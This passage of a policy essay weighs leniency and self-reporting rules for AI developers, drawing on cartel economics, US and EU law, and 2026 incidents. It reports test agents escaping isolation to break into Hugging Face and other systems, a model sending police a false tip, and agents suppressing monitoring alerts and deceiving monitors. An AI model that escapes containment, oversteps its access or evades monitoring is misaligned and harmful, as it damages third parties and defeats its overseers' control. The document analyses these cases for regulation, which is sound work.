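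The early rise is good evidence that leniency helped uncover cartels. The later fall is harder to interpret, because fewer companies may have been forming cartels, or the remaining cartels may have been better at staying hidden. Miller could observe only cartels that the government had discovered, and had to infer how many others there were.

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers see every cartel. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2009), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, found that enforcement without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised the prices cartels charged, so counting cartels alone would have missed part of the harm. However, the participants differ greatly from company directors and risk much smaller sums.

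Another experiment on collateral costs is a 2021 study by Bodnar and colleagues, which Lapenta describes. Participants acted as three sellers of the same product, who could agree on prices and then decide whether to confess. When victims could sue for damages, cartels became more stable and fewer participants confessed, though the fall in confessions was sizable but not statistically significant.

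Real companies that confess face the same risk. They seldom appeal the authority's decision, so it becomes final against them first, and victims can sue them earlier than the other cartel members. Legislatures have responded by limiting what these companies owe. In the United States, a cartel's victims can normally recover three times their losses, but a company with leniency may owe only the actual loss. The EU also bars courts from ordering the disclosure of leniency statements in damages cases. These rules reduce L in the formula for companies that report.

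They haven't stopped companies from losing interest in confessing. Applications in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. The pandemic can't explain most of this, since the average number of applications was already 42% lower in 2019 than in 2015. Several European countries had recently made it easier for victims to sue, and applications fell in most of them. But in some the fall began before the new rules, and applications fell similarly in the United States, which hadn't changed its rules. Lapenta concludes that the data can't establish the cause. Applications have since recovered somewhat. OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023, the most since 2016.

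A leniency program can also weaken the enforcement that gives companies a reason to confess. Lapenta cites a review of European Commission cartel decisions between 2006 and 2017, in which all but two of the investigations began with a company seeking immunity. An authority that receives so many confessions may stop looking for cartels itself, and companies may then see less reason to confess. Harrington and Chang modeled this effect in 2015 and found that a leniency program reduces the number of cartels if other enforcement stays as strong as before, but can increase it if the program draws staff away from other cases.

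In the example with a fine of $300 million and a collateral cost of $70 million, if the authority's own searches weaken and the chance of discovery falls from 40% to 20%, the formula puts the highest charge at which reporting still pays at $4 million, down from $78 million. US officials have drawn a similar lesson from experience. Powers, a deputy assistant attorney general, called severe sanctions, a heightened fear of detection, and transparent and predictable enforcement indispensable to leniency.

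Cartels are probably a favorable case for self-reporting. Every member holds evidence against the others and may confess first, so staying silent is riskier. An AI developer that breaks a rule alone has no such partners. Its employees, cloud provider or outside testers might still report it, but they don't usually escape a fine by doing so. Evidence from cartels may therefore overstate how many AI developers would come forward for the same reduction in fines.

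### The Justice Department's offer to companies

The US Department of Justice's policy of 10 March 2026, its first on self-disclosure to cover the whole department, is more relevant to companies that act alone. Under it, prosecutors will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses a crime, cooperates with the investigation and corrects the problem, unless certain aggravating circumstances apply. The policy excludes antitrust cases. It concerns federal crimes, so it wouldn't protect a developer from a civil fine under California's SB 53.

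A company that qualifies pays no penalty and doesn't have to accept an outside monitor, according to the law firm Davis Polk. If the misconduct was pervasive, egregious or repeated, prosecutors may still decline the case but don't promise to. Another law firm, Steptoe, reports that a company that narrowly fails to qualify can receive a fine 50% to 75% below the low end of the recommended range.

Kaplow and Shavell's basic theory recommends that a company that reports its own breach still pay something close to pS, the fine it could expect if it stayed silent. Forgiving the whole fine goes further than that, but collateral costs may justify the difference. Steptoe, citing data from Stanford Law School, reports that the average publicly disclosed foreign bribery investigation lasts about 39 months and costs nearly $1.6 million a month, or about $62 million before any penalty.

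Suppose a company would bear that $62 million whether it reported the bribery or prosecutors discovered it. If reporting cancels a $100 million fine, the company can expect to save money by reporting only when the chance of discovery is above 38%. For a $500 million fine, the threshold is 11%. The $62 million is an average for companies that publicly disclosed an investigation, so it may be far too high for a small case. Steptoe also sells advice to companies deciding whether to disclose, which gives it a reason to stress how difficult the decision is.

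The chance of discovery varies widely with the offense. Steptoe considers discovery close to certain for systematic overbilling in public health programs, because the government holds every claim and informants can share in what it recovers. The chance has been much lower for foreign bribery, where the evidence and witnesses are mostly abroad. Trade sanctions violations fall somewhere in between, because banks must report blocked payments. An AI model's misbehavior is probably unlikely to be discovered, like foreign bribery, if it happens only on the developer's own computers. A model that breaks into another company leaves traces with the victim, as a forbidden payment does with a bank.

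About 41% of companies in foreign-bribery cases had reported themselves, according to the same Stanford data. The data leave out companies that kept quiet and escaped discovery, so they don't show what share of all bribing companies confess. When the number of bribery cases fell in 2015, a department spokesperson partly blamed a slowdown in companies reporting themselves, which suggests how much the government relied on such reports.

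A company that must report quickly to earn leniency may also have to admit a violation before it knows how far the misconduct extends or who took part. Under sanctions law, each forbidden transaction can count as a separate violation, so a company that admits to one faulty control can later face many charges. The short state deadlines for reporting AI incidents could create a similar problem if investigators later find that the same flaw affected hundreds of sessions.

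### When leniency makes the breach more profitable

A company reports its own breach only if that is more profitable than staying silent. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) argue in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* that an offer generous enough to persuade a company to report itself also raises the profit it can expect from the breach. The company may then break the law on a larger scale before reporting itself.

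In the model, a company divides its effort between a lawful activity and a harmful one. In each period after the first, the authority has a 40% chance of discovering the harm done so far. The fine takes back part, but never all, of what the company has earned from the harmful activity. The company can report itself at the start of any period and receive a discount on the fine. Whether it is caught or reports itself, it then has to stop the harmful activity for good. The table gives the total expected harm, in the model's own units.

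| Share of the harmful activity's earnings that the full fine takes | No discount | 50% discount | 90% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 7.9 | 9.2 | 11.6 |
| One-third | 14.6 | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| One-sixth | 17.3 | 17.2 | 17.0 |

With the highest fine and a 50% discount, the company confesses at the start of the third period if the authority hasn't already caught it. The harm ends sooner, but the company does so much more harm in each period that the total rises by 17%. A 90% discount raises the total by 47%. With the lower fines, discounts reduce harm by less than 2%, while doubling the fine from one-third to two-thirds of earnings, with no discount, reduces it by 46%. Admati and colleagues conclude that a discount helps only where fines are much too low, and that raising the fines would then be better.

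In their model, a discount can never reduce harm if the company has only one chance to commit the breach, because there is no continuing activity to cut short. They find a similar problem with discounts for companies that monitor themselves. In one example, a company accepts a program that raises its chance of being caught from 40% to 60% in return for 40% off the fine, and expected harm rises from 7.1 to 8.7. If the law required the same program without a discount, expected harm would fall to 5.1.

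Other models of leniency give similar results. *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion* (Emons, 2020) models cartel members who choose how far to raise prices, knowing that higher prices make discovery more likely. If they care enough about future profits, leniency has no effect or even leads them to collude more.

Admati and colleagues criticize a policy under which federal prosecutors for the Southern District of New York offered to spare companies prosecution, fines and forfeiture if they reported fraud. The offer could apply even after whistleblowers or the press had exposed the fraud. Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning supports the criticism in such cases, because a company that already expects prosecution would confess in return for a much smaller reduction in its penalty.

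### What decides whether leniency reduces harm

Motta and Polo accept that leniency lowers the expected cost of forming a cartel, but find that leniency still benefits society when an authority lacks the budget to prevent cartels. In their model, the authority first reviews an industry and then has to prove its case. If a company confesses after the review begins, the authority no longer has to prove the case, so the high prices end sooner and staff can open new cases. The cartel may re-form later, but the authority interrupts it more often.

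Getting a company to confess before a review begins is much harder. Suppose an authority reviews 20% of companies and can prove half of the breaches among them. With a fine of $300 million, a company that has committed a breach expects to lose $30 million before it knows whether it will be reviewed, and $150 million once a review has begun. If the authority then offers a reduced fine of just under $150 million, the company will confess. The offer barely weakens deterrence, because the expected loss before companies are chosen for review is still about $30 million. But the authority gets no confessions from the 80% of companies it doesn't review. Motta and Polo also find that leniency fails if the authority has so few resources that companies don't expect it to prove its case.

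Admati and colleagues leave enforcement costs out of their calculations, so they don't count savings of this kind. They argue that any savings must be weighed against the additional harm, and that officials shouldn't assume the savings are larger. That seems right, but it also means that their table can't show whether a program is worthwhile for an authority that would spend the savings on finding other breaches.

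The size and timing of the discount matter too. In the example with a fine of two-thirds of earnings and a 50% discount, the company delays confessing because the discount will still be available later. If the discount were available only at the start of the second period, the company would be better off confessing then than staying silent. Working through the model's formulas gives an expected harm of 6.7, compared with 7.9 without a discount.

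A smaller discount would reduce expected harm further. With the same deadline, a 25% discount is just enough to make the company confess, and expected harm falls to about 5.3, a third less than with no discount. The company's profit from the breach barely changes, as in Kaplow and Shavell's theory when the charge for confessing is just below the expected cost of staying silent. With a 90% discount, harm would rise to 8.6 even with the deadline, because the company would do much more of the harmful activity in the first period.

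To set the discount this precisely, officials must know the chance of discovery. If it were 20% per period instead of 40%, the discount would have to be at least 46%. Officials would also have to know when the breach began, or a company could report an old breach as a new one. Admati and colleagues doubt that policymakers know enough to predict the effects of a discount, and that doubt is hard to dismiss when the authority has little experience of AI incidents.

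Their objection has less force when the company didn't choose the breach for profit. A developer rarely gains anything when its AI model breaks into another company's network. Still, a reduced penalty can make the developer less careful. Suppose a monitoring tool costs Fennimore $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of such an incident from 20% to 10%. If an incident costs Fennimore $30 million, the tool saves an average of $3 million a year and is worth buying. If leniency cuts the cost of an incident to $10 million, the tool saves only $1 million a year, so Fennimore doesn't buy it.

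Collateral costs can preserve some of this caution. If a reported incident costs Fennimore $70 million in lost business, the tool saves $7 million a year even when the authority forgives the whole fine. With a 19% chance of discovery and a $300 million fine, a company's expected cost is about $70 million whether it reports or stays silent, so full forgiveness hardly changes deterrence. With a 40% chance, the expected cost is $148 million for staying silent and $70 million for reporting, and charging companies that report slightly less than $78 million would be better than full forgiveness.

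In *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Admati and colleagues recommend compulsory monitoring, whistleblower programs and properly audited reporting duties instead of penalty discounts. These measures can raise the chance of discovery without making a breach more profitable. A higher chance of discovery also lets an authority set higher penalties for those who confess, so supporters of leniency have good reason to want these measures too.

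But better detection alone won't lead companies to report their breaches if confessing doesn't reduce the fine. With a 40% chance of discovery, a fine of $300 million and a collateral cost of $70 million, a company that confesses and pays in full loses $370 million, while one that stays silent loses $148 million on average.

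## What followed when AI developers disclosed incidents in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, AI developers had almost no cases from which to estimate the consequences of reporting their own breaches. Then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of real organizations. Outside researchers exposed another incident, which allows a rough comparison of how officials respond when a developer reports an incident itself and when it doesn't.

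| Incident | Who made it public | Whom the developer told | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI named its own models on 21 July | The public and the European Commission | Letter from 15 state attorneys general, EU request for information, lawsuit by California |
| OpenAI's agents target RubyGems in May | Outside researchers on 11 September | No formal report to the Commission | Commission contact with OpenAI; apparent mention in California's lawsuit |
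| Anthropic's models break into outside organizations | Anthropic, from 30 July | The public and the European Commission | EU request for information |
| An Anthropic model sends the police a false tip in July | Anthropic on 9 October | The police, after about two months | Public criticism from the police |

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where researchers and companies share AI models and data. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI was measuring the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks and had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction,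 Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, disclosed it first, on 16 July, and said it had gone to law enforcement (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). It didn't yet know who was responsible, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, the German broadcaster DW reported. On 21 July OpenAI said its models were responsible (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). OpenAI said it realized it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

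OpenAI therefore came forward when the victim already had evidence, a suspicion and an open complaint with law enforcement, so the case is poor evidence of how a developer would handle an incident that nobody else had noticed. Under the earlier formula for collateral costs, a company that faces no fine for silence gains by reporting only if being found out after concealing the incident would do more damage than reporting it. If the chance of discovery is 80%, the damage would have to be at least 25% greater. That may well have been true here, since hiding an incident from a police inquiry looks much worse than admitting it within a week.

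The response was friendly at first, with Delangue saying his company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. But in early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's directed OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the intrusion (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)). One member of the group said the model had operated without adequate safeguards or oversight (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

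Later that month, OpenAI paused development and testing of its most advanced models for two weeks and tightened its monitoring, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). The pause was an indirect setback, but the company chose it, and a reporting law is supposed to encourage developers to stop and repair faults.

### Why state law may not have required a report

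California officials said the breach didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident in the same words, and the definition has four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
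2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

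The third category doesn't cover the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but under the law a loss of control counts only if it physically injures someone, and nobody was hurt. The first two categories don't apply for similar reasons, which leaves only the fourth.

Arnold and Llerena examine each condition of the fourth category. The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions, which might count as deception, or they might just have used every available means to finish their task. The exemption for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. The last condition is the hardest, because better hacking ability makes a future disaster somewhat more likely, but so do most improvements in AI models, and this breach did limited financial damage.

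They wrote in July, when outsiders knew little about the agents' behavior. California has since alleged in its lawsuit that OpenAI's models conceal their misbehavior and try to deceive the systems monitoring them. If that is true, the deception condition is easier to meet, but the state would still have to connect the Hugging Face breach to a catastrophe on the scale the law describes.

A developer often needs a long investigation to answer such questions, but officials need the report before they can begin one. If the law had applied, OpenAI would have had to give the state little more than the date of the event and a short summary, which is less than it published voluntarily. If the officials were right about the threshold, SB 53's fine for failing to report was irrelevant to OpenAI's decision.

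Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed the gap on the governor's earlier veto of SB 1047, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

### The EU's uncertain definition

The EU AI Act's duty to report "serious incidents" is broader, but its trigger is vaguer. According to the guide from Agent Liability EU, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly causes death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious damage to property or the environment. A break-in at a technology company doesn't clearly qualify unless stolen or altered data counts as damaged property or the intrusion violates somebody's rights.

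Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covered the test. The Act exempts research before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. OpenAI meant to run a laboratory test, but part of it took place on another company's servers.

Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption probably puts the breach outside the reporting rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade body for small technology firms, pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, which supports the case that the breach was reportable. That argument doesn't apply to the unreleased model, and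 a future incident could involve only unreleased models.

OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The Commission couldn't fine such companies until 2 August, so both came forward before it could fine them, though they knew it soon could.

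act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. A report can still lead to more questions. In mid-October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, adds that the office had judged the documents they volunteered to be insufficient.

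A request for information is a mild response, and an authority should ask questions about a serious breach. But the Commission can fine a company for false or incomplete answers, so each answer exposes the company to another possible fine. A company that had kept quiet about a similar test and escaped notice would not face those questions.

### Incidents that OpenAI did not report

The AI Office got no such notice about RubyGems, an online registry where programmers download shared code. On 11 September, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026, in French).

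OpenAI disputes how serious the incident was. It said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. It also didn't report a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised message board. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may read the duty to report narrowly, as covering the Hugging Face intrusion but not lesser ones.

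OpenAI may also have failed to notice or understand what its agents were doing in May. Better monitoring would help with that, while a clearer definition would help if the company read the rule narrowly. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right, and both could be.

The two requests for information that Euronews described concerned the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's break-ins, both of which the companies had disclosed. As of mid-September, the unreported RubyGems incident had led only to informal contact. This fits Arnold and Llerena's warning that companies may face greater scrutiny if they volunteer information. But the Hugging Face breach was also the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents, so the Commission may have been responding to the harm rather than the disclosure.

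California's complaint mentions attacks on databases of widely used code, which seems to describe RubyGems, and on "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information". Those government databases probably include an Australian health portal, since Bot Mutiny lists access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, among the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. If the state does mean RubyGems, that incident reached court despite OpenAI's silence, but only because outside researchers had found it.

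On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, make developers monitor those models for serious incidents, and require stronger security throughout a model's development.

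OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would qualify. The RubyGems incident would not if the agents only retrieved public information, and the German website incident probably wouldn't either. The definition would therefore require OpenAI to report the incident it had already reported, but might leave out two that it hadn't. The monitoring duty would be a larger change, because it would make it harder for a developer to say it never noticed an incident.

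### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's disclosures are a better test of whether a developer will report an incident that others have missed. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, the company disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models during cybersecurity tests. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic called the models' behavior misaligned, which was more damaging than blaming the misconfiguration alone. UK government testers reported a separate incident.

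Constantin wrote in August that neither the early Anthropic incidents nor a similar one at Meta had triggered California's law. So Anthropic, like OpenAI, published information that the state apparently could not have fined it for withholding.

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described Claude models acting in unintended ways on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported in October that the police were angry that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it, a delay they called "unacceptable".

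If Anthropic had said nothing, the police would probably never have connected a message marked as spam with an AI company, so the disclosure brought Anthropic some bad publicity that silence would have avoided. At least the police objected to the delay. That gives a developer a reason to look harder and report sooner, if it intends to report at all.

Anthropic may also have expected officials to start asking questions. At the end of September, California's attorney general had announced a subpoena for OpenAI and said the state was monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Incidents are more likely to be discovered at a company that expects a subpoena than at one that relies on nobody looking, and publishing first lets the company explain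 the facts in its own words.

### How California used OpenAI's disclosures

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state is also seeking civil penalties.

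The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not under SB 53, so SB 53's $1 million cap doesn't limit these claims. An incident too minor to trigger SB 53's reporting duty can still lead to a major lawsuit, and a developer that checked only SB 53's fines would have badly underestimated what it could lose.

Much of the state's argument draws on information from OpenAI. The company said it learned of the breach from Hugging Face, which the California Attorney General cites as proof of "alarming gaps" in OpenAI's monitoring. The state also cites OpenAI's admission to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and uses nearly a decade of the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to argue that it understood the danger.

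Boone describes two further examples, both disclosures by OpenAI that Bonta cited in the lawsuit. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. A regulator would most want developers to publish findings like these, because other companies may have the same problem.

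OpenAI gave the figure of 80 to an office that was already investigating, and officials who have opened a case are supposed to use the answers they get. As far as the reporting shows, the two publications were not answers to a subpoena, so their appearance in the lawsuit gives other developers a stronger reason to withhold information.

The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the state, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents only in general terms. The state says nobody knows the true extent of OpenAI's violations because the company has not been transparent.

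OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying misaligned behavior.

A developer's lawyers could draw opposite conclusions from the complaint. Some might advise the company to disclose everything early, because partial disclosure can lead to accusations that it hid the rest. Others might advise it to publish only what the law requires and promise less about its safeguards, because prosecutors can quote its research against it. Which advice prevails may depend on whether the court gives OpenAI any credit for what it disclosed.

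### Punishing the report or the harm

The order of events suggests that the lawsuit was at least partly a response to the harm, not just a punishment for candor. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state began its investigation after the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the breach before OpenAI said anything. If OpenAI had stayed silent and investigators had traced the agents to it, the state could have brought much the same case and added an allegation of concealment.

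Anthropic also disclosed break-ins at outside organizations, but California's lawsuit names only OpenAI, so disclosure by itself was evidently not enough to make the state sue. The two companies also differ in other ways. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the state says OpenAI resisted its investigation and broke public promises about safety. With only two companies to compare, nobody can tell which difference mattered.

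Comparing disclosure with silence is harder still, because the public record includes only incidents that someone revealed. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers themselves. Suppose ten developers each hid an incident and outsiders exposed one. The public would see only the developer that was caught, so hiding would look riskier than it was.

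OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control far exceeds the handful of its incidents that the public knows in any detail. Many of the 80 may have been trivial, such as an agent briefly reaching a website it shouldn't have. But OpenAI is almost the only source for what happened in them, and Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that, as of late November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report. If the court makes OpenAI hand over the full list, outsiders could compare the incidents it disclosed with those it didn't.

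## Raising the chance that concealment is discovered

The less a developer expects to be caught, the less it gains from an offer to forgive its fine in return for a confession. Confessing would also make collateral costs certain, such as lawsuits and lost customers.

To make concealment riskier for a developer, an authority needs information from people the developer doesn't fully control. Five groups might supply it, and each sees a different part of the developer's work.

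| Source | Failure to enter the regime | Skipped test | Weak test | Silence about an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they know how staff ran it | Yes |
| Outside auditors | No | Yes | Yes, from test records | Yes, if the company logged it |
| Evaluators with model access | No | Seldom, but they can run the missing test | Yes, by repeating it | Seldom |
| Computing providers | Yes, for large training runs | No | No | No |
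| Injured third parties | Occasionally | No | Sometimes, if the harm shows an ability the test missed | Yes, if they notice the harm |

Auditors and evaluators work with companies already in the regime, so an authority that relied only on them would make hiding relatively more attractive. Employees and computing providers can offset this because they may know about unregistered models.

### What employees know and what they risk

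Engineers will often know if their company has trained an unregistered model, or has canceled or rushed a biology test. But employees cannot report a hazard that the company never looked for, or an ability that a model has hidden from everyone.

Speaking out can be expensive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million of vested shares at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

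Few studies examine why people take such risks. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers chosen at random from public lists of notable cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% were insiders, and at least 87% seemed to act partly for moral reasons. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and 20% to 30% unjustly lost their jobs. These figures are ranges because some cases lacked information.

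All 30 employees came forward and most became well known, so the study can't show what keeps other employees quiet. Retaliation may also help make a case famous, and if so, the figures overstate how common retaliation is.

Money was a motive in 27% of the cases, although only four of the 30 people used an official procedure that could have paid them. Beri and Baker recommend giving AI whistleblowers a share of the resulting fine. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays 10% to 30%. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI because some employees would be giving up very lucrative careers, though a higher share may not be needed if the fines are large enough. They also want a ban on retaliation, a well-staffed office that accepts anonymous tips, and advisers who can help employees judge whether they have reasonable grounds for a report.

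The reward has to stay below the fine. Otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a breach, collect the reward and split the profit.

A share of a small fine may also be too little to persuade anyone to report a breach. If California paid a whistleblower 30% of SB 53's maximum fine, they would receive $300,000. To match the $2 million that Kokotajlo risked, the fine would have to be about $6.7 million, even if the whistleblower were certain to win. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, the fine for a breach would reach that amount in a week.

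Daily fines can also give whistleblowers a reason to wait, because their share grows as the breach continues. A 10% share is worth $1 million after ten days and $30 million after 300. The risk that a colleague will report first makes waiting less attractive, and the authority could cut the percentage for each month of delay.

### Gaps in legal protection

California law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 to a government agency or a superior, as the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. For dangers that don't involve a violation of the law, SB 53 protects only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also show reasonable cause to believe that the danger stems from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly.

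Early drafts also covered contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Late amendments removed this coverage and cut the law's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

These limits could have mattered in the Hugging Face case. California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, so an employee who told them about it might not have been reporting a violation. Sayidali and colleagues consider it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and warned the government.

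A company that retaliates against a whistleblower in California faces a fine of up to $10,000. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the floor set by SB 53, takes in that much in less than eleven minutes. The employee can also sue, and the Institute for Law and AI expects damages and court orders to provide some deterrence. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law doesn't provide for compensatory or punitive damages and that its unclear remedies will lead to long lawsuits.

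Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill that would provide similar protections and extend them to contractors.

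Sayidali and colleagues support these measures but point out that the measures would void a confidentiality agreement only after an employee had spoken. An employee who doesn't know the agreement is unenforceable may never speak. The SEC treats imposing such an agreement as a violation in itself, and in fiscal 2024 one of its cases ended in an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues also want Congress to state explicitly that taking back an employee's shares counts as retaliation.

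The FRONTIER Act would give employees more to report, because it counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. But the bill's text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website contains no protection for employees who report these incidents. The bill would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, but the Under Secretary, the Commerce Department official in charge, would only have to review reports from developers.

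### Who reports first

If the law protects and rewards employees who report violations, they can expose a developer that breaks a rule alone, much as a cartel member can expose a cartel by confessing before the others.

Suppose the authority has a 10% chance of discovering a breach by itself, and each employee who knows about the breach has a separate 5% chance of reporting it. If n employees know, the chance of discovery is

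1 − 0.9 × 0.95ⁿ

With ten employees, the chance of discovery is 46%. If the fine is $300 million and the collateral cost is $70 million, silence costs the company about $171 million on average, while confessing costs $70 million if the authority forgives the whole fine. Confessing is cheaper even with only three employees.

The company could respond by telling fewer people. If only two employees know, staying silent again costs it slightly less than reporting the fault. Such secrecy also makes the model less safe, because the engineers who could fix the fault may not hear about it. The formula probably overstates the pressure to confess, since it treats employees' decisions to report as independent, and colleagues who all own shares in the company may all stay quiet.

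To make the company race its employees to report a breach, the authority has to refuse full forgiveness once an employee has reported it. Otherwise the company can wait to see whether anyone does. Anonymous tips add to the pressure to report early, because the company can't tell whether it is already too late for full forgiveness.

But the contest can discourage employees from raising problems inside the company. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first told someone at the company, which gives an employer a chance to correct the problem and report it. If the employer then confesses and the authority forgives the fine, an employee whose reward is a share of that fine receives nothing. So an employee who wants the reward has a reason to go straight to the authority.

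The authority could avoid this by dating the employee's claim from the internal warning and basing the reward on the fine it would otherwise have imposed. It would then have to fund rewards from another source. The warning would also need a reliable date. SB 53 requires large developers to maintain an anonymous internal channel, which could supply that date.

California already gives companies a milder reason to report promptly. The Institute for Law and AI notes that employees who report their employer are protected if they reasonably believe it missed the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. A company that has filed its report therefore has a reason to tell its staff, who might otherwise report it for failing to file.

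### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire an *independent verification organization*, a body licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety framework, governance and monitoring adequately control catastrophic risk, including risk from models that only the developer's staff use.

Developers would have to give the verifier timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. They could impose only narrow security rules that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften them first. If new information made an earlier favorable finding invalid, the verifier would have seven days to say so.

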